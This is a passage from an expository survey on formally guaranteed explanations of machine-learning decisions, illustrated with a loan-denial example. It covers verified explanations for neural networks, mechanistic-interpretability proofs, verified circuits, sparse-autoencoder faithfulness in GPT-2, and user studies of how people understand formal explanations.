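| Debt and history | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| History | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| Employment | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Debt | 16 | 9 | 56% |
| None | 80 | 44 | 55% |

In the row for history alone, students with a grade 4 history are denied in two of the five debt bands, and each of the other three employment types is denied in four. This gives $2 + 3 \times 4 = 14$ denials out of 20 combinations, or 70%. Her repayment history is therefore enough at a threshold of 70%, but the exact explanation needs all three facts.

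Inflated explanations widen each value into a range, so they use the same features but cover many more applicants. With the same three fields, the explanation becomes that the model denies every applicant who is not a student, has debt in band 2 or higher and has a history worse than grade 1. This rule covers 36 of the 80 possible applicants and has no exceptions. The officer may well find it more useful than a single fact that holds 70% of the time, so counting features is a poor way to compare the two.

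The 70% also depends on treating all applicants as equally likely. If four in five of the bank's applicants were students, with debts still spread evenly over the bands, the model would deny only 48% of those with a grade 4 history, so the probabilistic explanation would fit more approvals than denials. The formal school finds the same fault in LIME, whose reasons can fit both an approved and a declined application. A probabilistic explanation at least comes with a rate of exceptions, but that rate is of little use to the officer unless it is calculated for people like those who apply to her bank.

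### The cost of finding short explanations

Fixing another true fact can make the output less certain. Suppose the same model denies a student in debt band 4 with a grade 1 history. Fixing only her debt band gives a denial in 13 of 16 cases, or 81%. Also fixing her excellent history lowers this to 25%, because the model approves everyone else with that history. At a threshold of 80%, debt alone passes, but a program that tested debt and history together would reject them and might never test debt alone.

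The deletion algorithm therefore loses its guarantee. An exact explanation is minimal if no single feature can be removed. To confirm that a probabilistic explanation is minimal, a program may have to check every smaller set, and forty fields have about a trillion subsets. A common compromise is to accept a locally minimal explanation, which falls below the threshold if any single feature is removed. The result still depends on the order in which features are removed. For the employee above, removing history first gives {employment, debt}, while removing the other two first gives {history}. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* reports that in earlier experiments with decision trees, 99.8% of the explanations found this way contained no smaller valid set.

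A verifier can check an exact explanation by searching for one counterexample, but checking a probabilistic explanation requires counting to determine what share of inputs are counterexamples. For models written as logical circuits, deciding whether any set of at most $k$ features reaches a given probability is complete for NP<sup>PP</sup>, a class that combines a search over sets with a count for each set. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient algorithm can even guarantee an explanation within a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ of the shortest, for any $\alpha > 0$. Listing all $d$ features gives an explanation at most $d$ times as long as the shortest, so this result rules out almost any useful guarantee that covers every model and every input.

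Explanations are easier to compute for some kinds of model. Izza and colleagues prove that finding a locally minimal explanation for a decision tree takes polynomial time, and they give practical algorithms for naive Bayes classifiers. For random forests and binarized neural networks, whose weights and internal signals take only the values −1 and 1, *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* replaces exact counting with approximate counting or sampling. On the binarized networks, the explanations were between a third and two thirds shorter than exact ones. A twelve-feature explanation would shrink to between four and eight features, which may still be too many.

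### Guarantees on length and precision together

Blanc and colleagues avoid the hardness results by settling for a weaker guarantee. Their algorithm has to succeed only for most inputs, and they compare the length of its explanations with an average for the whole model instead of the shortest explanation for the applicant in question. The algorithm works for any model with yes-or-no features and needs only the model's outputs.

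The idea is to use a surrogate decision tree without ever building it. A tree that imitates a complicated model may be far too large to construct, but explaining one decision takes only the path that the applicant follows. The algorithm works out that path step by step:

1. Estimate how often the model's output changes when some features receive new random values.
2. Find the feature that would make the output most stable once its value is known. Add it to the explanation and fix it at the applicant's value.
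3. Repeat until the path reaches a set length.
4. Test on random inputs whether the chosen features determine the output with an error of at most $\varepsilon$. If they do not, return no explanation.

Suppose the officer wants at most 10% error for at least 90% of applicants. Roughly, the unseen tree can meet this target if it disagrees with the model on at most 0.5% of inputs. If more than 10% of applicants reached leaves with an error above 5%, those leaves alone would push the disagreement above 0.5%. Because all the explanations come from the same tree, applicants who follow the same path receive the same reasons.

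Stability is a better guide than precision for choosing which features to include in an explanation. Suppose the output depends on whether two features differ. Knowing either one alone leaves both outputs equally likely, so a method that always adds the feature with the largest gain in precision can't distinguish these two from irrelevant features. Blanc and colleagues show that such a method may add every irrelevant feature before it includes both relevant ones.

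The length of the explanation depends on $\varepsilon$, on the share of applicants for whom the algorithm may fail and on the average length of the shortest exact explanations, but not on the total number of features. The result is striking in theory, but the limit it gives on length is too large to be useful in practice. If the shortest exact explanations have two features on average, and $\varepsilon$ and the failure rate are both 10%, the formulas in the proof allow about $10^{58}$ features, ignoring constant factors. The actual explanations could be much shorter, but Blanc and colleagues report no experiments. Their proof also assumes that all inputs are equally likely.

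### What three features can capture

In *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, Koriche and Bounia (2026) look for one short set of features that works across all applicants. To score a set, they draw an applicant at random and then a second who matches the first on the chosen features. The error is the probability that the model decides the two cases differently. Their algorithm provably comes within a chosen margin of the lowest error possible with $k$ features.

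In the experiments, this margin was 0.35. Since the error can never exceed 0.5, the theorem guaranteed very little, and the algorithm used only a hundredth of the samples that the proof requires. Yet on nine public datasets, the error was at most 0.004 above the true minimum, which Koriche and Bounia could calculate because the models had at most 20 features. A simple method that adds the best single feature at each step was at most 0.018 above the minimum and took less than a second, while the algorithm took up to 41 minutes. The algorithm did better on artificial functions that depend on several features in combination, where the simple method nearly always failed. With about 60 features, the algorithm took several hours, and no feature passed its filter for influential features.

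These experiments measure how much error short explanations introduce for particular models, which the complexity gap theorem cannot do. For a small neural network trained on the Credit-G loan data, the best three features were checking-account status, loan duration and savings, each reduced to a yes-or-no test. Applicants who matched on all three received different decisions 24.7% of the time. For a network trained on COMPAS data, the lowest error with three features was 13.8%.

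These figures also limit how faithful a surrogate can be. If the model denies a share $p$ of the applicants in a group, two random members receive different decisions with probability $2p(1-p)$, and a surrogate that gives the whole group one answer is wrong for at least the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$. A surrogate restricted to three of these yes-or-no features therefore cannot have a fidelity above about 86% on the loan data or 93% on the COMPAS data. Both limits assume that features vary independently, which real applicants' features do not. A decision tree can do better by testing different features on different paths. An officer would still read only three tests per application, but the whole tree could use up to seven features.

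## Do guarantees reach neural networks and language models?

Verifiers can handle single decision trees and many tree ensembles, but neural networks are harder. A network passes an application through layers of units. In a common design, each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs that sum or zero, whichever is larger. If we knew which units output zero, the network would reduce to one linear formula and the query would be easy to answer. But a verifier may have to check both cases for every unit, which gives about a million combinations for 20 units and about $10^{30}$ for 100.

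In practice, verifiers skip most of these combinations. They first calculate how far each unit's output can move when the input varies, and use this to calculate a pessimistic limit on the network's final scores. If the decision stays the same even at that limit, the proof is complete. Otherwise the verifier splits one unit into its two cases and repeats the calculation for each. Repeated splitting would eventually settle every query, but it could take far too long on a large network, so users set a time limit and some queries end without an answer.

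### Reasons for a single classification

Most experiments use images, which have many more features than a loan application. According to *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025), VeriX, an established tool for abductive explanations, makes one query per feature. A handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset has 28 × 28 pixels, so it takes 784 queries.

These tools also prove less than the original definition requires. An abductive explanation normally lets the free features take any value at all, but here each one may move by at most $\epsilon$ from its value in the case being explained:

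$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon \;\text{ and }\; x'_S = x_S \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') = f(x)$$

Suppose a loan network scales every field between 0 and 1, and $\epsilon$ is 0.05. An applicant's debts of 43% of income can vary only between 38% and 48%. If the explanation leaves out debts, the officer knows that no change within this range, even combined with similarly small changes to the other omitted fields, would reverse the denial. She doesn't know what the model would do if the debts were 20%, so she can't conclude that they were irrelevant.

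Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, speed up the process by freeing many pixels in one calculation. It would be a mistake to test pixels separately and then free all those that pass. In the four-feature loan model, the denial survives a change to feature 1 alone or to feature 3 alone, but changing both leads to an approval. FAME therefore adds up the worst effects. For each rival class $i$, a fast approximate verifier gives a limit $b_i$ on that class's score minus the chosen class's score for the unchanged image. It also gives a limit $c_{ij}$ on how much pixel $j$ could add to this difference. The pixels in a set $A$ can all vary together if

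$$b_i + \sum_{j \in A} c_{ij} \le 0 \quad \text{for every rival class } i$$

If there is one rival class with $b_i = -1$, and four pixels could add 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5, the first three can be freed together because they add at most 0.9. The fourth has to stay fixed. FAME then recalculates the limits and looks for more pixels to free.

On a small convolutional network for digits, FAME's explanations averaged 122 pixels and took under six seconds each. Those from VeriX+, an improved version of VeriX, averaged 160 pixels and took 57 seconds. FAME's explanations are sufficient for the real network, but they can include unnecessary pixels because the limits are approximate. An exact solver removed about nine more pixels. The gains varied across the four networks in the main comparison, and on one of the traffic-sign networks FAME's explanations were slightly longer than those from VeriX+ (333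 features against 313). Boumazouza and colleagues also report what they believe are the first formal explanations for a residual network, a deeper design, on a dataset of small colour photographs.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) tests what appears to be the largest network with published explanations of this kind. The network has about 230,000 units and 17.2 million weights, and it came from earlier work on training networks to be provably robust. Under the usual definition, explaining one digit took four hours on average, and the explanation contained 452 of the 784 pixels. The verifier had not shown that any of these pixels was necessary. Each was included only because the query about it reached the 60-second limit.

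De Palma and colleagues therefore sort the pixels into three groups: those the verifier has proved can vary safely, those for which it has found an altered image that changes the classification, and those it could not settle. Unsettled pixels can still vary in later queries, which makes altered images easier to find. This cut the time to about 74 minutes per digit. The average explanation had 207 pixels with a known altered image and 249 unsettled ones. These averages come from only three images. In one illustrated digit, the pixels with known altered images outline a recognisable change in its shape, which could make more sense to a reader than a list of hundreds of pixels.

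Their program, FaVeX, also saves time by reusing work. Successive queries differ by only one or a few pixels, so FaVeX starts each query from the case splits of the previous one. When it searches for an altered image that changes the classification, it starts with the one that came closest in the previous query and varies only the newly freed pixels. On networks with 20 or 100 units, FaVeX was up to 16 times faster than earlier methods.

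A loan network would be easier to explain in one respect, because it has forty fields instead of 784 pixels. Explaining a digit on the 20-unit network took about a minute even before these improvements. Exact reasons therefore seem feasible for a small loan network, at least for small changes to the application. However, both papers ran their main experiments on images.

### Turning a mechanism into a proof

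An abductive explanation identifies the inputs that guarantee an output, but not the steps in between. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover those steps by reverse-engineering a trained network into an algorithm that people can follow. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests whether knowing the algorithm reduces the computation needed to prove something about the network.

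Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each tiny transformer has one layer with a single attention head, which combines information from the four positions in a weighted average. The models were trained from different random seeds, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. The property to prove is that a model answers correctly on at least a share $b$ of all $64^4$ inputs (about 16.8 million). This property covers every possible input, while the explanations above cover only a small region around one case.

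Each proof consists of a program that calculates $b$ from the model's weights and a mathematical argument that, whatever the weights are, the program never returns more than the true accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. The longest proof runs the model on every input.

The weights suggested a simple mechanism in which the attention head gives larger numbers more weight, about 3.4 times more for each increase of one, and the model outputs the number with the most weight. This allows several shortcuts in the proof. One is to check only inputs with at most three distinct numbers, which is enough because the head takes a weighted average. To cover (3, 17, 50, 8), one checks inputs such as (3, 3, 50, 8) and (17, 17, 50, 8), which keep the largest and the last number and use at most one other. If the model is right on all of these,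 it must also be right on the original. The proof assumes the worst possible value for any detail of the model it leaves out, so a shortcut can lower $b$ but cannot make the claim false.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies. The table shows four of them, with averages over the 151 models.

| Strategy | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
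| Check only inputs with at most three distinct numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Also take the worst case for different parts of the model separately | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Also replace the attention scores with a cheap approximation | $2^{21}$ | 31.6% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. The third is sixteen times shorter again, but its bound drops another 25 points, to 70%. Even that bound depends on understanding the model. When different parts of a model depend on the same number, taking the worst case for each part separately may combine two different values of that number. The third proof reduces the resulting error by using the mechanism to identify which parts hardly vary with some of the numbers. Without that step, its bound falls to 35%.

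More faithful accounts of the mechanism gave tighter bounds. In these models, larger numbers get higher attention scores, and this pattern accounts for nearly all the variation in the scores. Some of the shortest proofs keep this pattern and treat everything else as error. Across the 151 models, proofs of the same length gave tighter bounds when the pattern was more dominant. For the proof strategy with the clearest trend, dominance explained 41% of the variation in the bounds, so other factors also mattered.

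These proofs put an upper bound on how often the model can fail, whereas Rao's complexity gap theorem implies only that a simpler surrogate is wrong somewhere. The proofs can also expose a poor interpretation, because they must assume the worst case for any part of the mechanism the interpretation misses, which weakens the bound. But a weak bound may also come from a clumsy proof, so it does not alone show that the interpretation is false.

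The main obstacle is that small errors compound. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, each of which has a good simple approximation. When Gross and colleagues approximated the matrices separately and assumed that the leftover errors combined in the worst way, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the resulting bound on accuracy worthless. For example, a hundred errors of 0.01 with random signs usually add up to about 0.1, but without knowing the signs, we can only prove that the total is at most 1.

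Such errors have many more chances to combine in a deep network. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors stay small in practice. One of their suggestions is to estimate the typical error instead of proving a limit on the worst one. That might work for larger models, but the result would not be a guarantee.

### Circuits that provably match the network

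For most networks, nobody has a complete account like the one for the four-number task. Researchers look instead for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces a certain behaviour when the other components are fixed at constant values, such as zero. They usually check the circuit only on a sample of inputs, but Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that its output stays close to the full network's for every input in a region.

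Verifiers normally examine one model, so Hadad and colleagues join the two into one. They place a copy of the circuit next to the full network, feed both the same input $z$ and ask the verifier to limit the difference between their outputs:

$$\|f_C(z) - f(z)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ in the region}$$

Here $f$ is the network, $f_C$ is the circuit and $\delta$ is the tolerance. The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and removes one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier can still prove the limit. The paper compares this with the same procedure using sampled inputs, on image classifiers from earlier verification research. The components were single units for MNIST and convolutional filters for the other datasets.

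| Dataset | Components (sampled) | Components (verified) | Sampled circuits that held throughout the region | Time per verified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (digits) | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

All the verified circuits held throughout the region, as the method ensures. They had only one to three more components on average than the sampled circuits, but the sampling procedure took less than a second. On every dataset, more than half of the sampled circuits failed somewhere in the region despite passing the test on the sampled inputs. An auditor who trusted such a circuit might therefore be wrong about an input only slightly different from those tested.

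Fixing the other components at constant values can also mislead, because the network may never produce those values in use. A second kind of query therefore runs the full network on a separate input and gives the components outside the circuit the values that this input produces. The verifier checks every such input in a region. Circuits that Hadad and colleagues had found using zeros or average values passed this test in only 33% to 63% of cases, depending on the dataset.

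### How small is a minimal circuit?

People generally find smaller circuits easier to interpret, but a circuit can be minimal in several senses. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two yes-or-no inputs and six nodes and combines the nodes by XOR. XOR, written $\oplus$, gives 1 if an odd number of the values are 1, so two copies of the same value cancel out. The nodes are

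$$v_1 = x_2,\quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1,\quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2,\quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0$$

The copies of $x_1$ cancel, and so do the copies of $x_1 \oplus x_2$. Only $v_1$ remains, so the network always outputs $x_2$. Each of the following circuits matches the network's output on every input.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one node whose removal breaks the circuit | $\{v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4, v_5\}$ |
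| Locally minimal | Removing any single node breaks it | $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of nodes breaks it | $\{v_2, v_4\}$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer nodes | $\{v_1\}$ |

The circuit $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ looks minimal when nodes are removed one at a time, but $v_2$ and $v_3$ can be removed together. The circuit $\{v_2, v_4\}$ has no superfluous nodes, yet a reader would see $x_1$ in both nodes and might conclude that the output depends on $x_1$. If $x_1$ stood for a protected characteristic, an auditor could raise a false alarm even though the circuit is exact and cannot be reduced.

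The deletion algorithm needs only one pass because a sufficient set stays sufficient as it grows. A circuit, however, can stop working when it gains a component, as in the example, where $\{v_1\}$ works but $\{v_1, v_2\}$ does not. Hadad and colleagues prove that adding components never breaks a working circuit if the circuit must pass both kinds of query over suitable regions and the components' values meet a further condition. Under these conditions, one pass gives a subset-minimal circuit.

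Under the same conditions, the smallest circuit is the smallest hitting set for the blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal breaks the circuit. The program looked only for blocking sets with up to three members, which gives a lower limit on the circuit's size. Some circuits from the one-pass method were this size, which proves that they were the smallest possible.

These guarantees depend on the verifier. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers remain limited for state-of-the-art models, and their experiments do not include language models.

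### One layer of a language model

The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million parameters in 12 blocks. Each block updates a list of 768 numbers for every word or word fragment in the text. Individual units inside a block rarely have one clear meaning, so researchers train replacement networks that imitate one step of the computation with a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Another language model usually labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it. An auditor can then read the labels of the active features.

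Rewording an input can change which features appear, even if its meaning stays the same. The auditor needs to know whether the language model itself has changed its computation or whether only the replacement network has reacted differently. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, address part of this problem by bounding the gap between the two. Let $M$ be the step in the language model, $R$ its replacement and $H$ a region of internal values that includes those for the original sentence and its reworded versions. They look for the smallest $\delta$ for which they can prove

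$$\|M(h) - R(h)\|_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \text{ in } H$$

The expression on the left is the largest difference in any of the 768 numbers. The verifier gives an upper limit on the true gap, and a search for points in the region where the gap is large gives a lower limit. Some replacement networks reproduce the output of a processing step. Others, called sparse autoencoders, reconstruct the block's running list of numbers from a few features, so in their case $M$ returns its input.

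The sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 has 24,576 features in a single layer between two linear steps. Ladner and Althoff combine the two linear steps so the verifier never has to build a region with 24,576 dimensions. A typical check of one sentence at one block takes about 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

The gaps were substantial at every layer of GPT-2. For the sparse autoencoder at layer 1, $\delta$ was just under 1, about as large as the changes that rewording caused in the language model's own values. The gaps were larger in later layers. Their lower limits also rose, so imprecise verification cannot fully explain the increase.

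Training for verifiability narrowed the gap. Ladner and Althoff retrained the autoencoder for layer 6, penalizing differences that could occur anywhere in the region instead of only those on sampled inputs. The certified limit fell by about 90%. The autoencoder also used 81% fewer active features, or about 14 on average, so an auditor would have fewer labels to read.

Only two or three of the original 20 strongest features provably stayed in the top 20 across the reworded versions. The verifier can prove that a feature stays if fewer than 20 others have a highest possible value that matches or exceeds its lowest possible value. The other features may have stayed in many of the reworded versions, but the proof does not rule out that they dropped out in some.

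A replacement network should change its features when the model changes its computation. Even when Ladner and Althoff reworded the sentences only slightly, GPT-2 changed its next-word prediction in 21% of cases, so they attribute much of the instability to GPT-2 itself. This seems plausible, since the gap between the model and the retrained autoencoder is much smaller. The auditor then has a more faithful view of the computation, but because the computation shifts with the wording, the features she reads for one wording may not apply to another.

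The proofs cover one layer at a time. Covering the whole model would require showing that every possible output of one block lies within the region verified for the next. At layer 6, the region was about five times too small for this. Larger regions produce looser limits, a problem Gross and colleagues also had when they combined errors in a much smaller transformer. Ladner and Althoff also applied their method to single layers of newer models, including Llama 3.2 1B (1.2 billion parameters), but they leave verifying a whole language model to future work.

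Even when the gap is small, the certificate guarantees only a layer's outputs. It would not detect a replacement that produces the right outputs by different internal steps, as in Olah's absolute-value example. It also does not test whether the labels describe the features correctly. As Ladner and Althoff point out, a faithful replacement may lack a feature for something dangerous. The auditor would then see nothing to investigate.

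### Explaining a closed model with an open one

All the verifier-based methods need the model's weights. A bank that uses a commercial language model over the internet usually receives only the text it generates and, from some providers, the probabilities of a few likely words. The bank could explain an open model that gives similar answers and treat that explanation as evidence about the commercial one. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) measures how well this works for eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, but does not prove any guarantees.

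Their main test uses BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each question, they calculate the log-odds $\ell$, which measure how strongly the model favours one answer over the other. They then delete a sentence from the prompt and take the change in $\ell$ as that sentence's attribution. Two models can give the same answers but depend on different sentences, so Chlenski and colleagues measure agreement on both answers and attributions. They use $r^2$, the share of variation in one model's values that a linear formula can predict from the other's.

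The median $r^2$ across pairs of models was 0.72 for predictions and 0.45 for attributions. Deleting single words instead of sentences lowered agreement on attributions to 0.17. The 0.45 is well below the 0.91 from repeating the measurements, so random variation does not explain most of the disagreement, but it is above the 0.18 from shuffling the attributions. An open model that predicts like a closed one may therefore be a poor guide to which parts of the text influenced the closed model.

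But the comparison with 0.72 makes the difference look larger than it is. If two models both favour "yes" when the answer is yes and "no" when it is no, their predictions form two clusters and $r^2$ is high even if the models have little in common within each cluster. Among questions whose correct answer is "yes", the median $r^2$ was 0.50 for predictions and 0.43 for attributions. Among the "no" questions, it was 0.41 and 0.43. When both models answered correctly, agreement was higher on attributions than on predictions. These results weaken the claim that models agree on answers but not on reasons. They do not make the attributions any more transferable, since about half or more of the variation remains unexplained.

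Attention did not predict another model's attributions well either. Among the open models, average attention patterns agreed closely, with a median $r^2$ of 0.90, but one model's attention typically explained only about 0.5% of the variation in another's attributions. So even when two models attend to the same parts of a text, an auditor could learn almost nothing from one model's attention about which sentences change the other's answer.

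An open model can be more useful on selected cases. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to explain GPT-4o. In the third of prompts where one passage most strongly supported the answer, Qwen identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time. Random guessing would be right 29% of the time, and a simple method based on shared words was right 63% of the time. On the remaining prompts, Qwen was right 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its own answer did not help identify the cases where its explanation would transfer to GPT-4o.

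If the provider reveals word probabilities, the bank can measure the closed model's attributions by deleting sentences, without relying on Qwen. Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because they did not provide these probabilities. If a closed model returns only decisions, the bank can still apply the sampling bound to a surrogate, as long as the provider does not change the model. But the bound does not prove that the surrogate gives the right reason for the denial the officer is reviewing.

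## Do people understand formally correct explanations?

A verifier can prove that an explanation is true of the model, but it cannot check whether the loan officer understands it. Researchers in formal logic have often assumed that people understand logical formulas, because every symbol has an exact meaning and can be translated into English. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this assumption in *STL*, using rules that govern a team of simulated robots. On average, participants did slightly worse than they would have done by approving every rule without reading it.

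### Approving rules that allow a loss

The task used a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team has to avoid the red robots, reach a flag and bring it home. Participants saw the starting positions and a specification, which is a set of constraints that blue's movements must satisfy. Siu and colleagues wrote the specifications in signal temporal logic, which can state that something must hold always, or at some point, within a given period. Participants had to decide whether blue was certain to win if it followed the specification. If $\varphi$ is the specification and $p$ is a plan for blue, the specification is valid when at least one plan satisfies it and

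$$\forall p:\quad p \text{ satisfies } \varphi \;\Rightarrow\; p \text{ wins}$$

This has the same form as the definition of a sufficient set of features, with plans in place of applications. Suppose a specification requires blue to stay away from red and reach the flag within 20 moves, but not to carry the flag home. Many plans that satisfy the specification would win, but a plan that stops at the flag also satisfies it and doesn't win, so the specification is invalid.

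The 62 participants were volunteers from the general public and formal-methods research groups. Each judged 30 of 60 specifications as "valid", "invalid because no plan can satisfy it" or "invalid because blue could still lose". They earned \$5 plus 67 cents per correct answer, with a bonus for the highest score. On average they got 13.6 answers right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would score 33%, and always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid.

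Participants' most common error was to accept specifications that allowed a loss. They misjudged these more often than not, but judged most valid specifications correctly. Both effects were large. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan instead of checking whether any plan could lose. This kind of mistake is dangerous in a reviewer because it means approving a rule that allows failures.

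The participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, with a difference of only 0.09 standard deviations. Those who knew more about formal methods scored somewhat higher (a rank correlation of 0.28). However, the 13 participants who rated themselves as familiar with the field were very confident whether or not their answers were correct.

Each specification appeared as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. Participants liked the text best, but the format had no significant effect on accuracy. The text version translated every symbol, so unfamiliar notation cannot be the only cause of the errors. The number of symbols, which ranged from 17 to 49, had no significant effect either, although errors were slightly more common in longer specifications. With 62 participants, the study could have missed moderate effects of format or length.

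The officer's task is easier in one respect, because the verifier has already proved that an abductive explanation fixes the output. But she still has to judge whether the model's behaviour is acceptable. If she learns that the model denies everyone with debts above 40% of income and less than two years in the job, she should ask whether anyone who meets both conditions deserves a loan, such as the applicant whose "new job" is the old job after a merger. This is again a search for a counterexample, the step that many participants seem to have skipped. She might do better than they did, because she knows lending well and they were new to the game.

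Siu and colleagues also checked how often researchers had tested their claims that people can interpret formal specifications. They searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned temporal logic together with interpretability, explainability or transparency, and found 25 that made this claim. Three cited social-science research in support, and none tested the claim on anyone other than the paper's authors. The search covered only temporal logic, so it does not show how often researchers test abductive explanations on people.

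### Readers with training

The earlier experiments that Siu and colleagues review suggest that a short course in reading formal explanations would help a bank's officers only to a limited extent. All the participants in those experiments had at least some training in formal methods.

Rick Vinter and colleagues found that computer scientists trained in Z, a language for specifying software, did not always reason logically about specifications written in it. Some used shortcuts from everyday language, such as treating a case as relevant to a rule because it mentioned the same things. Participants were more likely to reason informally when a specification referred to things in the real world. This is a concern for loan explanations, which are full of familiar terms such as debt and income. Years of experience predicted accuracy best, while short courses helped people read the notation but not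 interpret it correctly.

Bollin and a colleague obtained better results with students taking a course on specification. The students correctly interpreted 89% of the symbols in Z, but only 79% of the logical implications and 63% of the operations whose specifications were incomplete.

Greenman and colleagues tested students and researchers on linear temporal logic, which is related to the logic in the robot study. One task was to decide whether a sequence of events satisfied a formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed these answers and found higher accuracy than in their own experiment. This is unsurprising because checking one sequence is easier than considering every possible plan, and participants chose between two answers instead of three. Even so, participants found it harder to judge sequences that violated the formula than sequences that satisfied it. In one round, their accuracy on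 the violating sequences was not significantly better than chance.

### Explanations that point slightly to the wrong place

The robot study shows that an exact statement can be hard to use, but not how much exactness helps a reader. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by giving four groups explanations with different amounts of error.

Their 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, saw curves that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. There was no model. A program drew each curve as a random walk of 200 points and added a 30-point-wide peak (Class A) or valley (Class B). The random walk had its own peaks and valleys, so people could not easily tell which one mattered. A heat map highlighted the part of the curve that supposedly determined the classification. In the fully correct version, it covered exactly the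 added peak or valley, apart from some noise to make it look realistic. In the other versions, Baer and colleagues shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the added peak or valley.

Participants first classified 20 curves and learned the AI's answer after each one. They then predicted its answers for 20 more curves without feedback, where guessing would give 50% accuracy. Finally, they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

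| Overlap with the right place | Participants | Average accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | Described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 |

Scores in the first group were split, which the averages don't show. With fully correct heat maps, 23 of the 51 participants correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, while many of the others scored close to chance. Someone who guesses has less than a 1% chance of scoring 16 or more, so nearly all of these 23 must have learned something. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody scored above 15. Less accurate heat maps therefore reduced the number of people who could predict the AI well to zero, rather than making everyone a little worse.

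At 70% overlap, about 21 of the 30 highlighted points were still in the right place, but accuracy was only slightly better than guessing. This supports the demand for guarantees, since an explanation that is mostly right may be nearly useless to the reader.

The experiment does not show whether small errors matter. Accuracy was 6.6 points lower at 85% overlap than at 100%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Between 70% and 55% overlap, accuracy fell by only 1.9 points, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a drop of ten points or more. They see signs of a threshold between 70% and 100%. I find the evidence weak, because accuracy at 70% was already so close to guessing that it could hardly fall further. The estimated losses from 100% to 85% and from 85% to 70% are similar (6.6 and 8.1 points), which would also fit a steady decline that stops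 when people are guessing.

Even with fully correct explanations, 28 of the 51 people in the first group scored below 80%. The random walk sometimes obscured the added peak or valley, so even someone who knew the rule might have made some mistakes. But the more important reason is probably that the heat map showed people where to look and left them to work out the rule. An abductive explanation that covers only the applicant's exact figures, without proved ranges, leaves the officer with a similar task.

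Predicting the AI well also didn't always mean understanding it. Of the 23 people who predicted well with correct heat maps, 12 described the right pattern, nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Some of the last 11 may have understood the pattern without being able to put it into words. The others may have learned to use the heat map without learning the pattern, so an officer who can predict the model's decisions may still be unable to explain them to an applicant.

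People's ratings of their own understanding were unreliable. In the 70% group, 40% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the fully correct group. These ratings were somewhat related to accuracy when the heat maps were fully correct, but almost unrelated in most comparisons when the heat maps contained errors.

The experiment's design limits what we can conclude about surrogates in two ways. Every heat map in the 85% group was slightly wrong, whereas a surrogate with 85% fidelity is right about most applicants and completely wrong about the rest, so we cannot infer how people would cope with such a surrogate's explanations. Everyone also received a heat map, so the experiment does not show whether the worst ones misled people or just gave them no useful information.

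### Reading a rule and remembering it

Surrogates usually take the form of rules or weights. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) compared the two. They trained neural networks to classify wines as high or low quality and mushrooms as edible or poisonous, then explained the networks with a small decision tree, a weighted sum, or a mixture of both. Each surrogate agreed with its network on 90% of the test cases, so differences between the groups could not come from fidelity.

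The 340 participants predicted the network's output for 40 cases. In some trials they could see the explanation, and in others they had to rely on memory. They then tried to change the output in 40 more cases by altering one of six features.

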